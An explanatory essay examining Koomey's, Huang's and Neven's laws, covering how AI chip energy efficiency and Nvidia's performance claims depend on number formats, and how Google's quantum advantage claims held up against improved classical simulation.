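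Results for AI chips depend on which operation researchers count. A chip can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits. Arithmetic with fewer bits takes much less energy but is less precise, which AI models tolerate well. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research group Epoch AI, compared 43 chips at 32 bits and found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 3.3. Epoch AI calculated efficiency by dividing each chip's top speed by its rated power, which is reasonable for chips that run around the clock.

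Efficiency has grown faster when measured in 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every 2.4 years, and attributes the gain mainly to new chips.

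The fastest recent estimate, a doubling every 1.57 years, is the same as Koomey's original one. It comes from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), who in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* tracked 16-bit operations per watt for the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so for earlier years the series uses their 32-bit speed. The switch to 16 bits, together with the tensor cores that Nvidia added in 2017 to speed up the matrix arithmetic in AI, raised performance roughly tenfold. Without that gain, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years.

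Figures for three Nvidia chips in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) also suggest that efficiency gains have slowed. The P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores, used 14.14 joules per trillion 16-bit operations. The A100 of 2020 used 1.28, and the B200 of 2024 used 0.44. Efficiency therefore doubled every 1.2 years from 2016 to 2020, while Nvidia was introducing tensor cores, and every 2.6 years from 2020 to 2024. Three chips are a small sample, but the slower rate matches the one Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000.

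| Measured by | Machines | Operation counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues | Computers of all kinds, 1946–2009 | Nordhaus's common scale | 1.57 years |
| Koomey | The same data after 2000 | Nordhaus's common scale | 2.6 years |
| Prieto and colleagues | Supercomputers, 2008–2023 | 64-bit | 2.29 years |
| Epoch AI | 43 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 3.0 years |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 2.4 years |
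| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips | 16-bit | 2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia chip of each year, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, then 16-bit | 1.57 years |

Koomey's law has therefore slowed for any fixed kind of operation. It keeps its old rate only if the operation changes, which amounts to redefining the law. People who train AI models do benefit from smaller formats, but the gain is limited because a number can lose only so many bits before it is useless.

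Scientific computing, which needs 64-bit numbers, benefits little from the change. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by operations per watt on a 64-bit benchmark. In June 2026 the leader reached 73.28 billion operations per second per watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the top three machines were the same as six months earlier.

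### Efficiency in typical use

In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD proposed tracking typical-use efficiency, which they defined as a computer's peak speed divided by its average power over a year of normal use, with both measured relative to a base year. Most computers run at full speed only 1% to 2% of the time, so the energy they use while idle matters more to their owners than their efficiency at full load. For servers tested from 2009 to 2016, efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years, and typical-use efficiency every 1.7 years.

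The two authors projected that efficiency in typical use would double every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020. According to WordDisk's *Trend indicating the number of computations per unit energy dissipated doubles*, AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, which is a faster doubling, every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had passed the target of a 25-fold gain it set in 2014. AMD designed its chips to meet that target, so this success, like that of Moore's law, is partly due to planning.

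There is also a limit to how much a computer can improve on the new measure by wasting less power while idle. Such savings raise its score even if each computation uses as much energy as before. If idle time accounts for 80% of a laptop's electricity, eliminating that consumption makes the laptop five times as efficient, and any further gain has to come from full-load efficiency. Koomey and Naffziger expected full-load use to dominate laptops' consumption again during the 2020s. AI chips rarely sit idle, so full-load efficiency has always been the relevant measure for them.

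### How much room is left

Feynman's limit was too remote to be of much use, so Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a nearer one for conventional chips. They added up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

Physics sets a minimum for the first. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a transistor that switches reliably needs some ten to several hundred times more. Ho and colleagues assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. For the wires they used

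E = C_L · L · N · V²,

where C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. They then drew values at random from a plausible range for each quantity, many times over.

The middle estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Since the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to one-sixteenth as many 16-bit operations, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. That is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, or 7.7 more doublings. At 2.6 years per doubling, conventional chips would reach the ceiling around 2042. The estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, which would move the date by about six years, and growth would probably slow before then.

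Much of the remaining room for efficiency gains depends on lowering the voltage. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, and the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues considered is about 0.25. The industry's roadmap projects 0.6. Energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the wires would use about six times as much at 0.6 volts as at 0.25. The voltage has barely moved in two decades, so the 207-fold figure looks optimistic unless engineers find a way to lower the voltage.

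Other researchers think the trend will end sooner. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and describes the trend as already flattening. The B200 uses 440 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, so by that estimate only about two doublings remain. The paper cites Ho and colleagues for its floor, but their ceiling on efficiency works out to about 3.4 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, some thirty times lower.

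Both limits apply only to chips that turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle exceed them, as could optical or analog circuits. Ho and colleagues excluded all three from their estimate, and reversible circuits have proved very hard to build.

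## Huang's law: how fast graphics chips improve

Koomey's law kept its old rate only in a data series that switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers partway through, and Nvidia's figures for Huang's law switch number formats more than once. Huang's law is about graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed them to draw images, but the chips also suit AI models, because running those models mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales at over 90%.

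### What Nvidia has claimed

At Nvidia's 2018 developer conference, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law gave only a tenfold speedup. He called this "a supercharged law", according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry. Tekla Perry of IEEE Spectrum named it after him in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (2018), which also reported his view that people should count advances in chip architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits.

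A gain of 25-fold in five years means a doubling time of

5 / log₂ 25 ≈ 1.08 years.

Huang's figure of a tenfold gain in five years under Moore's law works out to a doubling every 18 months. That is the rate in the version of the law about chip speed, and chipmakers had stopped meeting it about ten years before Huang made the comparison. The version with a doubling every two years gives a 5.7-fold gain over the same five years.

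In 2020 Christopher Mims, a Wall Street Journal columnist, declared Huang's law the new Moore's law. The Chip Letter quotes his definition, that chips for AI "more than double in performance every two years", and a figure from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally put the gain at 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, a doubling every eleven months. Both statements can be true, but over ten years the definition requires only a 32-fold gain, while Dally's rate gives about 2,000-fold. The measure had also changed from simulating molecules to AI inference, which means running a trained model.

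Later versions of the claim differ in period and scope. Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) extended his series to a thousandfold gain in ten years. Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years at the Computex trade show in 2024, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The investment firm BOND published Nvidia's 2025 estimate for a whole computing facility. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) claimed a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. For the next ten years, Huang hopes to "double or triple performance every year at scale", according to a press report on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum.

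| Claim | Quantity | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2018 | Speed of molecular simulations | 25-fold in 5 years | 1.1 years |
| Mims, 2020 | Performance of AI chips | More than 2-fold in 2 years | Under 2 years |
| Dally, in Mims's column | Inference speed of one chip | 317-fold in 7.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Dally, 2023 | Inference speed of one chip | 1,000-fold in 10 years | 1.0 year |
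| Huang, 2024 | Peak AI speed of one GPU | 1,000-fold in 8 years | 0.8 years |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Peak AI speed of a facility | 225-fold in 8 years | 1.0 year |
| Dally, 2026 | Inference speed of one GPU | 5,000-fold in 12 years | 1.0 year |
| Huang's hope | Performance "at scale" | 2- to 3-fold every year | 0.6 to 1 year |

Most of these rates are close to one doubling a year, partly because several are based on the same few chips. Nvidia's facility, for example, used 46,000 GPUs in 2016 and 11,000 in 2024, so its 225-fold gain is about 940-fold per GPU, nearly the thousandfold gain Huang claimed. The rates also depend on the starting date. Huang's 2024 claim starts in 2016, and by Dally's figures Nvidia's best chip became only 5.4 times as fast in the four years before that.

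### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally's 2023 chart begins with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The axis is labeled in 8-bit operations, but the K20X had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and its figure is for 32-bit numbers. The 2016 and 2017 figures are for 16-bit numbers.

He divided the gain into four factors, and his 2026 talk updated them for the B200, a GPU of 2024 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

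| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | About 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | About 5,000 |

Dally didn't give the factor of 13 in his talk, but the other factors imply it. The factors multiply to the totals, though that doesn't make the split right. The Next Platform, a trade publication, split the same thousandfold gain differently, with 4 for shorter numbers, 100 for architecture and 2.5 for manufacturing.

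The disagreement over shorter numbers is about whether to count energy savings or speed. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of 16. But a chip's speed usually only doubles each time the number of bits halves. The H100, for example, performs one quadrillion 16-bit operations per second or two quadrillion 8-bit ones. Measured by speed, going from 32 bits to 8 therefore contributes a factor of four, and the rest of the speedup must come from other changes.

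Dally's factors also don't account for rising power use. He explains the gains from shorter numbers and larger instructions as energy savings, and in 2026 he estimated the manufacturing gain from performance per watt. If all the factors were right, energy efficiency would have risen a thousandfold, and speed would have risen even more, because the chips also draw more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power rating of Nvidia's best chips grew 8.6% a year, or about 2.3-fold in ten years. Since speed rose only a thousandfold, Dally's factors together probably overstate the energy savings by a factor of about 2.3.

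### Which gains Nvidia could repeat

Nvidia went from using 32 bits to represent each number to 16, then 8, then 4. Only two more halvings would bring it to one bit. Dally thinks GPUs can go well below four bits, noting that some codes average less than one bit per symbol. But he conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after four bits will be harder.

Using four-bit numbers was already difficult because four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. Engineers also clip the rare large numbers, treating them as smaller than they are, so that the 16 available values are close together where most of the numbers lie. According to Dally, clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Each method recovers some of the accuracy lost by using short numbers,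 which leaves less for the next method to recover.

The energy savings shrink too, because shorter numbers reduce the energy of moving data only in proportion to their length. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used 47% of the energy. Eliminating that energy use would have improved efficiency by a factor of at most 1.9, unless the rest of the accelerator also used less.

**Larger instructions.** Before a GPU can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against 1.5 for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, so almost all of the energy went into overhead. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four tables of numbers. It performs 64 multiply-and-adds for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. The energy per multiply-and-add falls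 from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 Dally gives for larger instructions.

His slide slightly overstates the change because it measures the two overheads differently. The 2,000% for the simple instruction is relative to the arithmetic alone, while the 22% for the matrix instruction is roughly the overhead's share of the total. Relative to the arithmetic, it would be 27%. The overhead still fell sharply, but Nvidia can't repeat a saving that large. By 2026 the overhead was down to about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

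From 2012 to 2024, Nvidia moved from a "28 nm" manufacturing process to a "4 nm" one. Dally measured a threefold gain from this change, less than the sevenfold gain the names imply. He expects smaller gains from future processes, which fits the small density gains TSMC plans.

**Skipping zeros.** Many of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half the weights if at least two in every group of four are exactly zero. Developers have to set those weights to zero and then retrain the model so that the others compensate. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that nobody uses the feature, although Nvidia doubles its headline speeds by counting it. Dally wants to skip more zeros, but he said it took him four or five years to find any method that worked well in practice.

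Part of the gain came from using more silicon. The B200 joins two chips, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and Nvidia counts them as one GPU. "We kind of cheated a little bit", Dally said of this factor, and he later told the audience that the 5,000-fold gain was really 2,500-fold. Nvidia can keep adding chips as long as customers pay for the extra silicon and power. It planned to use four chips in Rubin Ultra, a GPU scheduled for 2027.

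### The 2024 claim on a fixed measure

Huang's figure of a thousandfold gain from 2016 to 2024 compares the P100's 16-bit speed, 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200's 4-bit speed, which is 20,000 trillion if the chip skips calculations involving zeros. Removing one change at a time shows how much of the gain comes from the choice of measure.

| Measure | Gain, 2016 to 2024 | Doubling time |
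|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own | 1,053-fold | 0.80 years |
| Without skipping zeros | 526-fold | 0.89 years |
| Operations multiplied by the bits in each | 132-fold | 1.14 years |
| The same, for each piece of silicon | 66-fold | 1.32 years |

Because this measure multiplies operations by bits, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. This is a strict standard, since shorter numbers are useful, but it applies equally to every chip. Even so, Nvidia's chips improved 66-fold, about four times what Moore's law would give with doubling every two years.

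Most of that gain came early. On the strictest measure, speed rose 16-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the A100 of 2020, doubling every year. From the A100 to the B200 it rose only fourfold, doubling every two years. Three chips are too few to establish a trend, and the next generation may reverse the slowdown. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia planned for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to perform 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second without skipping zeros, using two pieces of silicon. That would be five times the B200's speed, though they expected Rubin to draw about 1,800 watts, compared with 1,100 for the B300, an improved Blackwell chip. Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra to be twice as fast as Rubin with twice the silicon, so each piece would be no faster.

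### Independent measurements of speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Even their fastest-growing series rose more slowly than Nvidia claims. Excluding gains from skipping zeros in calculations, speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and speed on 32-bit numbers every 1.67 years. Using only the best chip of each year shortened the 16-bit doubling time to 1.32 years. Speed on 64-bit numbers took from 2.05 to 3.79 years to double, depending on how many 64-bit units the chips contained. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, doubled only every 3.4 years.

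Epoch AI found much slower growth across about 170 chips from Nvidia and other makers. Their speed in 16-bit calculations grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The Chip Letter quotes a later version of the estimate, with a doubling time of 2.5 years.

Epoch AI tracks ordinary operations separately from those done on tensor cores, the units that multiply whole tables of numbers, so neither series includes the jump that came when chips first had tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, because both kinds of unit compete for the same space on a chip. Their method better describes what buyers gained between 2007 and 2025. For forecasting, Epoch AI's slower rate seems the better guide, since Nvidia could add tensor cores only once.

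Even the joined series at a fixed number of bits do not hold that number quite constant. Nvidia's tensor cores do "32-bit" work in a format called TF32, which Epoch AI labels as 19-bit in its data. Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as 32-bit, which raises the growth rate they calculate from 2020 on.

By Mims's definition, which requires a doubling in under two years, Huang's law held for 16-bit and 32-bit speed on Nvidia's data-centre chips but failed for 64-bit speed and in Epoch AI's wider sample. Nvidia's version, a doubling about every year, holds only because the company keeps changing which operation it counts, so it belongs with the laws that people redefined. The original claim, about simulating molecules, is the hardest to judge because Nvidia's later figures measure something else.

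Critics foresaw part of this. In 2020 Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech, a technology website, argued that the law could not exist without Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that chip designers were making the easiest improvements first. He was mostly wrong about Moore's law, since manufacturing contributed only a factor of about three. His point about easy improvements looks stronger now that the instruction overhead is nearly gone and number formats are down to a few bits. The Chip Letter proposed a weaker law, under which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a falling rate.

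### What a dollar buys

Faster chips have also become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the release prices of Nvidia's best chips rose 22.7% a year. Across all 102 chips, 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, but among the chips with a known price, 16-bit speed per dollar grew only 41% a year, doubling every two years. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that speed per dollar grew 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

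These prices are uncertain. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find reliable prices for about a third of the GPUs they studied. The result also depends on which costs the price includes. One Epoch AI comparison adds an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server to each chip's price, which makes the price more realistic but harder to compare with figures for the chip alone.

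In a 2026 series, Epoch AI avoided list prices and estimated what customers had actually bought and paid for. It covers 24 chips from several makers, and for each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it divides the total performance sold by the total spent:

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ).

Here i stands for each type of chip, and performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement. Epoch AI adjusted the spending for inflation. On this measure, a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The plausible range is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years.

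Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Blackwell chips, so the 49% mostly reflects one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, because purchases in early 2023 included a large share of cheaper chips. Three years of data can't show whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

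What particular buyers got also differed from the average. The data list Google's and Amazon's own chips at the cost of having them made, without the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. Google's TPU v6e therefore offers nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules for China, offers less than a third of the H100's.

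The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, according to Epoch AI, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, performance per dollar again doubled every 1.7 years. Part of the agreement is luck, since the comparison uses only two chips.

### Whether AI work is the right measure

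Huang's answer to the complaint that Nvidia keeps changing the measure is that the company can design the architecture, chip, system, software libraries and algorithms together, as he told TechCrunch in January 2025 (Slashdot, *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*). A customer who runs AI models wants more answers for the same money and has no reason to care whether they come from smaller transistors or from numbers stored in fewer bits.

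This is a reasonable defence, because a change of format can be real progress for these users if the shorter numbers don't make the answers worse, and there is good evidence that they need not. Researchers found that many models remain just as accurate with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2023) reposted. More recently, NVIDIA used 4-bit arithmetic to train every large language model in one round of MLPerf, an industry-wide benchmark.

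For AI, the relevant test is how fast chips do real work, but Nvidia's headline figures mostly give peak speed. Nvidia reports that its Blackwell GPUs trained one large model up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of GPUs from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. The peak figures had implied a fivefold gain.

| Measure | Gain from Hopper to Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Operations multiplied by bits, per piece of silicon | 1.3-fold |
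| The same, per GPU | 2.5-fold |
| Delivered training speed, best MLPerf result | 3.2-fold |
| Peak speed, 4-bit against 8-bit | 5-fold |
| Inference in a 72-GPU rack, Nvidia's 2024 claim | 15-fold |
| Inference, Nvidia's January 2025 claim | More than 30-fold |

The two largest figures come from Nvidia's presentations. Patel and colleagues describe the 15-fold claim, and TechSpot reports the one from 2025. Both claims may be true. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share it must constantly exchange data. Nvidia connected 72 GPUs in one rack with very fast links, and they spend less time waiting for data than GPUs in smaller groups. This gain comes from connecting the GPUs, so someone whose model fits on one chip would not see it.

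Memory also limits many users. When a language model writes its answer, the hardware has to read all of the model's weights for every token (a word or part of a word) unless it can serve many users at once. Dally says this step depends much more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Bandwidth has doubled less than half as often as arithmetic speed, so peak speed overstates the improvement for this kind of work. Shorter numbers help, but halving the bits only halves the amount of data to read.

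Better software can make measured performance grow faster than peak speed. Dally reported that software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf, and that by late 2022 the newer H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 results from 2.5 years earlier, which is a doubling every eleven months. Both speedups are the best cases from a list of tests, and some of the improvement came from engineers learning to use speed that the chip already had.

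A measure based on today's AI work also favours new chips, because Nvidia designed them for it. In Nvidia's facility figures, peak speed rose 63-fold from 2016 to 2022, while the number of tokens the facility could produce in a year rose 1,160-fold, from 50 billion to 58 trillion. The test used a kind of language model that few people ran in 2016 and that chips from that year handle badly. Economists face the same problem with price indexes, which differ depending on whether they use the old or the new basket of goods. For scientists who need 64-bit numbers, AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's, because Nvidia gave up 64-bit units to make room for AI arithmetic.

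Because Huang counts algorithms as part of his law, forecasters who use it can also count the same progress twice. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Forecasters often multiply such algorithmic gains by hardware gains, but a hardware figure based on Huang's law may already include better algorithms. Skipping zeros, for example, could be counted in both figures, because the chip does the skipping but only after researchers have pruned and retrained the model.

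## Neven's law: how fast quantum computers gain on ordinary ones

Better algorithms improve the figures for Huang's law, but they count against Neven's law, because a faster program for ordinary computers narrows the lead that quantum computers have over them.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, physical systems (in Google's case, tiny superconducting circuits) that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. To describe n qubits in full, an ordinary computer needs a number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2^n possible strings of n zeros and ones. That means 16 amplitudes for four qubits and about nine quadrillion for 53. But measuring the qubits gives only a single string at random, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. So 53 qubits can't simply do the work of nine quadrillion computers, and researchers know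 of only some problems on which quantum computers would help.

### A laptop, a desktop and a million processors

Neven's law grew out of a few months of tests at Google, described in Quanta Magazine's 2019 article *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* In December 2018, Google's researchers ran a calculation on their best quantum chip and reproduced it on a laptop. In January they ran the same test on an improved chip and needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the result. By February no ordinary computer in the building could do so, and Neven was asking for more time on Google's servers to run jobs that used a million processors. In May he told a Google symposium that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate.

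The 2004 paper *Quantum Computers* had already included a similar argument that if qubit counts doubled every 18 months, speed would grow much faster, because adding a single qubit was enough to double it.

The claim follows from two premises. Suppose first that the number of qubits a chip can put to good use grows exponentially from a starting value n₀, with doubling time T:

n(t) = n₀ · 2^(t/T).

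Suppose also that the cost of simulating the chip on an ordinary computer doubles with each qubit, so that it is proportional to 2^n. The advantage A of the quantum computer then grows as

A(t) = 2^(n₀ · 2^(t/T)).

Suppose a quantum computer has 53 qubits and the number doubles every five years. The computation needed to simulate it on an ordinary computer rises by a factor of 2^53, or about 10^16, in the first five years and by 2^106, or about 10^32, in the next five. Under ordinary exponential growth, the two factors would be the same.

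Neven supported the first premise by arguing that falling error rates had let his engineers build larger chips at an exponential pace. The second premise comes from quantum mechanics and from what programmers know about simulating it. Without the first premise, the growth is no longer doubly exponential. If Google added ten qubits every year, the advantage would multiply by about a thousand each year, which is still ordinary exponential growth.

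Popular accounts sometimes miss that Neven's law describes doubly exponential growth. In *Neven's Law*, the consultant Marin Ivezic writes that a quantum processor might quadruple in power while an ordinary chip doubles, but that would only be exponential growth with half the doubling time.

### Qubits and errors on Google's chips

Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits in October 2019, and its Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105. The count nearly doubled in a little over five years, which is much slower than the pace during the winter when Neven formed his idea.

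The number of qubits is only part of what makes a chip hard to simulate. A quantum program applies gates, which are operations on one or two qubits, in layers called cycles. Each gate sometimes goes wrong, and the errors accumulate. If ε is the error rate per qubit and cycle, a program with n qubits and d cycles has a fidelity, roughly the chance that nothing goes wrong, of about

F = e^(−ε·n·d).

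With 53 qubits and 20 cycles, Sycamore's fidelity was only 0.2%. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) explains that noise kept it from running longer programs. Since n and d appear in the formula only as a product, halving the error rate lets engineers double the size of the program at the same fidelity by adding qubits, cycles or both.

The table shows the largest tests that Google reported on three chips. The error rates for 2019 come from LaRose's *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), those for 2023 from the Google team's *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), and those for 2024 from Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024).

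| Chip | Qubits used | Cycles | Qubits × cycles | Fidelity | Two-qubit gate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 2019 | 53 | 20 | 1,060 | 0.2% | 0.62% |
| Sycamore, 2023 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Willow, 2024 | 103 | 40 | 4,120 | 0.1% | 0.18% |

Willow's spec sheet lists its error as 0.14%, but on a different scale from the other two. Converting it to their scale raises it by about a quarter, to 0.18%. Errors therefore fell 3.5-fold in five years, halving about every 2.8 years, while program size grew 3.9-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. The two changes match closely after accounting for the slightly lower fidelity.

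This is the best evidence for the first premise. Google's researchers came closest to giving a rate in 2019, when they expected computational performance to double "every few years", according to smart2zero's *Google processor achieves quantum supremacy*. If performance means the size of program a chip can run, it has doubled that often.

Three chips are too few, however, to show that the growth is exponential. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made this objection when the law was new. Quanta Magazine had quoted him as saying that progress in the field put the burden of proof on those who think large quantum computers can't work, and some readers took this as support for Neven. In *Quanta of Solace*, he replied that he was reluctant to fit any curve through "a set of numbers that so far hasn't exceeded about 50".

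His caution was reasonable, because over so short a range a straight line fits about as well as an exponential, and it still does. Google's largest test chips had 53 qubits in 2019, 70 in 2023 and 105 in 2024. A straight line from the first to the last passes through 88 in the spring of 2023, and an exponential passes through 85, both well above the actual 70. The growth also depends on which chip is counted first. Hackett (2019) reported in *Google Claims ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Marking a Major Milestone in Computing* that Google had designed a 72-qubit chip called Bristlecone before Sycamore, then scaled back to the smaller chip for the 2019 experiment. Counted from Bristlecone, the number of qubits has grown by less than half.

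Google's more recent work has concentrated on reliability. In October 2026, Rosenfeld and Gidney announced in *Bringing the magic* that the company had demonstrated magic state cultivation on its hardware. Magic states are specially prepared qubits that an error-corrected computer needs for some of its operations. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any program that lacks those operations, however many qubits the program uses, so any lasting quantum advantage depends on magic states. Kitson (2026), in *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique*, reports that the experiment cut error rates about 40-fold. It ran on Willow, a chip then almost two years old. If qubit counts doubled every five years, Google would have had a chip with about 135 qubits by that date, though it may not have published results from every chip it has built.

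Error correction also changes which qubits to count, because it spreads the information in one qubit over many so that the machine can detect and repair errors. On Willow, Google protected one qubit with grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 qubits, and each larger grid halved the error rate. The field had sought this exponential improvement with size for almost thirty years. But the largest grid and its helper qubits take up nearly the whole chip to protect one qubit, so if n in Neven's formula means protected qubits, the series starts at one. The Conversation had warned in 2019 that error correction might make machines much more complex with little gain in power.

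Rose's law, a simpler relative of Neven's law, holds that the number of qubits on a chip doubles about every 18 months. It is named after Geordie Rose, a founder of the quantum computer maker D-Wave. The law specifies a quantity and a rate, so anyone can check it. Google's chips would have needed about 570 qubits by the end of 2024 to keep up, more than five times what Willow has. IBM's counts grew faster than the law predicts, from 127 in 2021 to 433 a year later.

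But the number of qubits means little by itself. In 2023 IBM used a 127-qubit machine for a physics simulation that the company presented as beyond ordinary computers, and other researchers then ran the same simulation faster on ordinary ones. LaRose lists five papers that did so or contributed to it. Ordinary computers had still not matched Google's 67-qubit test from the same year.

### How 10,000 years became 86 seconds

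The task in Google's tests is random circuit sampling. The chip applies randomly chosen gates to its qubits, measures them and repeats this about a million times, producing about a million strings of bits. Some strings are more likely than others, and an ordinary computer has to work out which ones to produce a similar set. The task has almost no practical use, but researchers chose it because it is about as hard to simulate as a quantum program can be.

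In October 2019, *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Martinis and Boixo) reported that Sycamore had done the task in 200 seconds and that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years. Google's team estimated the 10,000-year figure by running parts of the calculation on Summit and its own servers and extrapolating the total, according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of simulation methods. For large circuits, the team split the qubits into two halves and simulated each exactly, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of cycles grows.

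IBM, which had built Summit, was able to reply two days before the official announcement because NASA had accidentally posted Google's paper that September. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, estimated that Summit could do the task in about two and a half days, and more accurately than Sycamore had. They proposed storing all nine quadrillion amplitudes, some 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, on Summit's disks as well as in its memory. The running time would then grow linearly with the number of cycles instead of exponentially.

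LaRose considers the claim unsubstantiated because IBM never ran the calculation. Even so, the claim showed that Google's estimate depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. It also showed why ordinary computers can't keep up this way for long, since each added qubit doubles the storage needed. Frontier, a later supercomputer, has about 762 petabytes of memory and disk combined, enough for 56 qubits. It would need about 1,500 times as much for 67 qubits.

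Other researchers found ways to avoid storing the full quantum state. They treated the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and looked for the order of multiplying them that required the least computation. In early 2020 one team estimated that the calculation would take 195 days on Summit. In March 2021 two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced the samples in five days on 60 GPUs, though the samples were not independent. That November they and a colleague produced independent samples in 15 hours on 512 GPUs.

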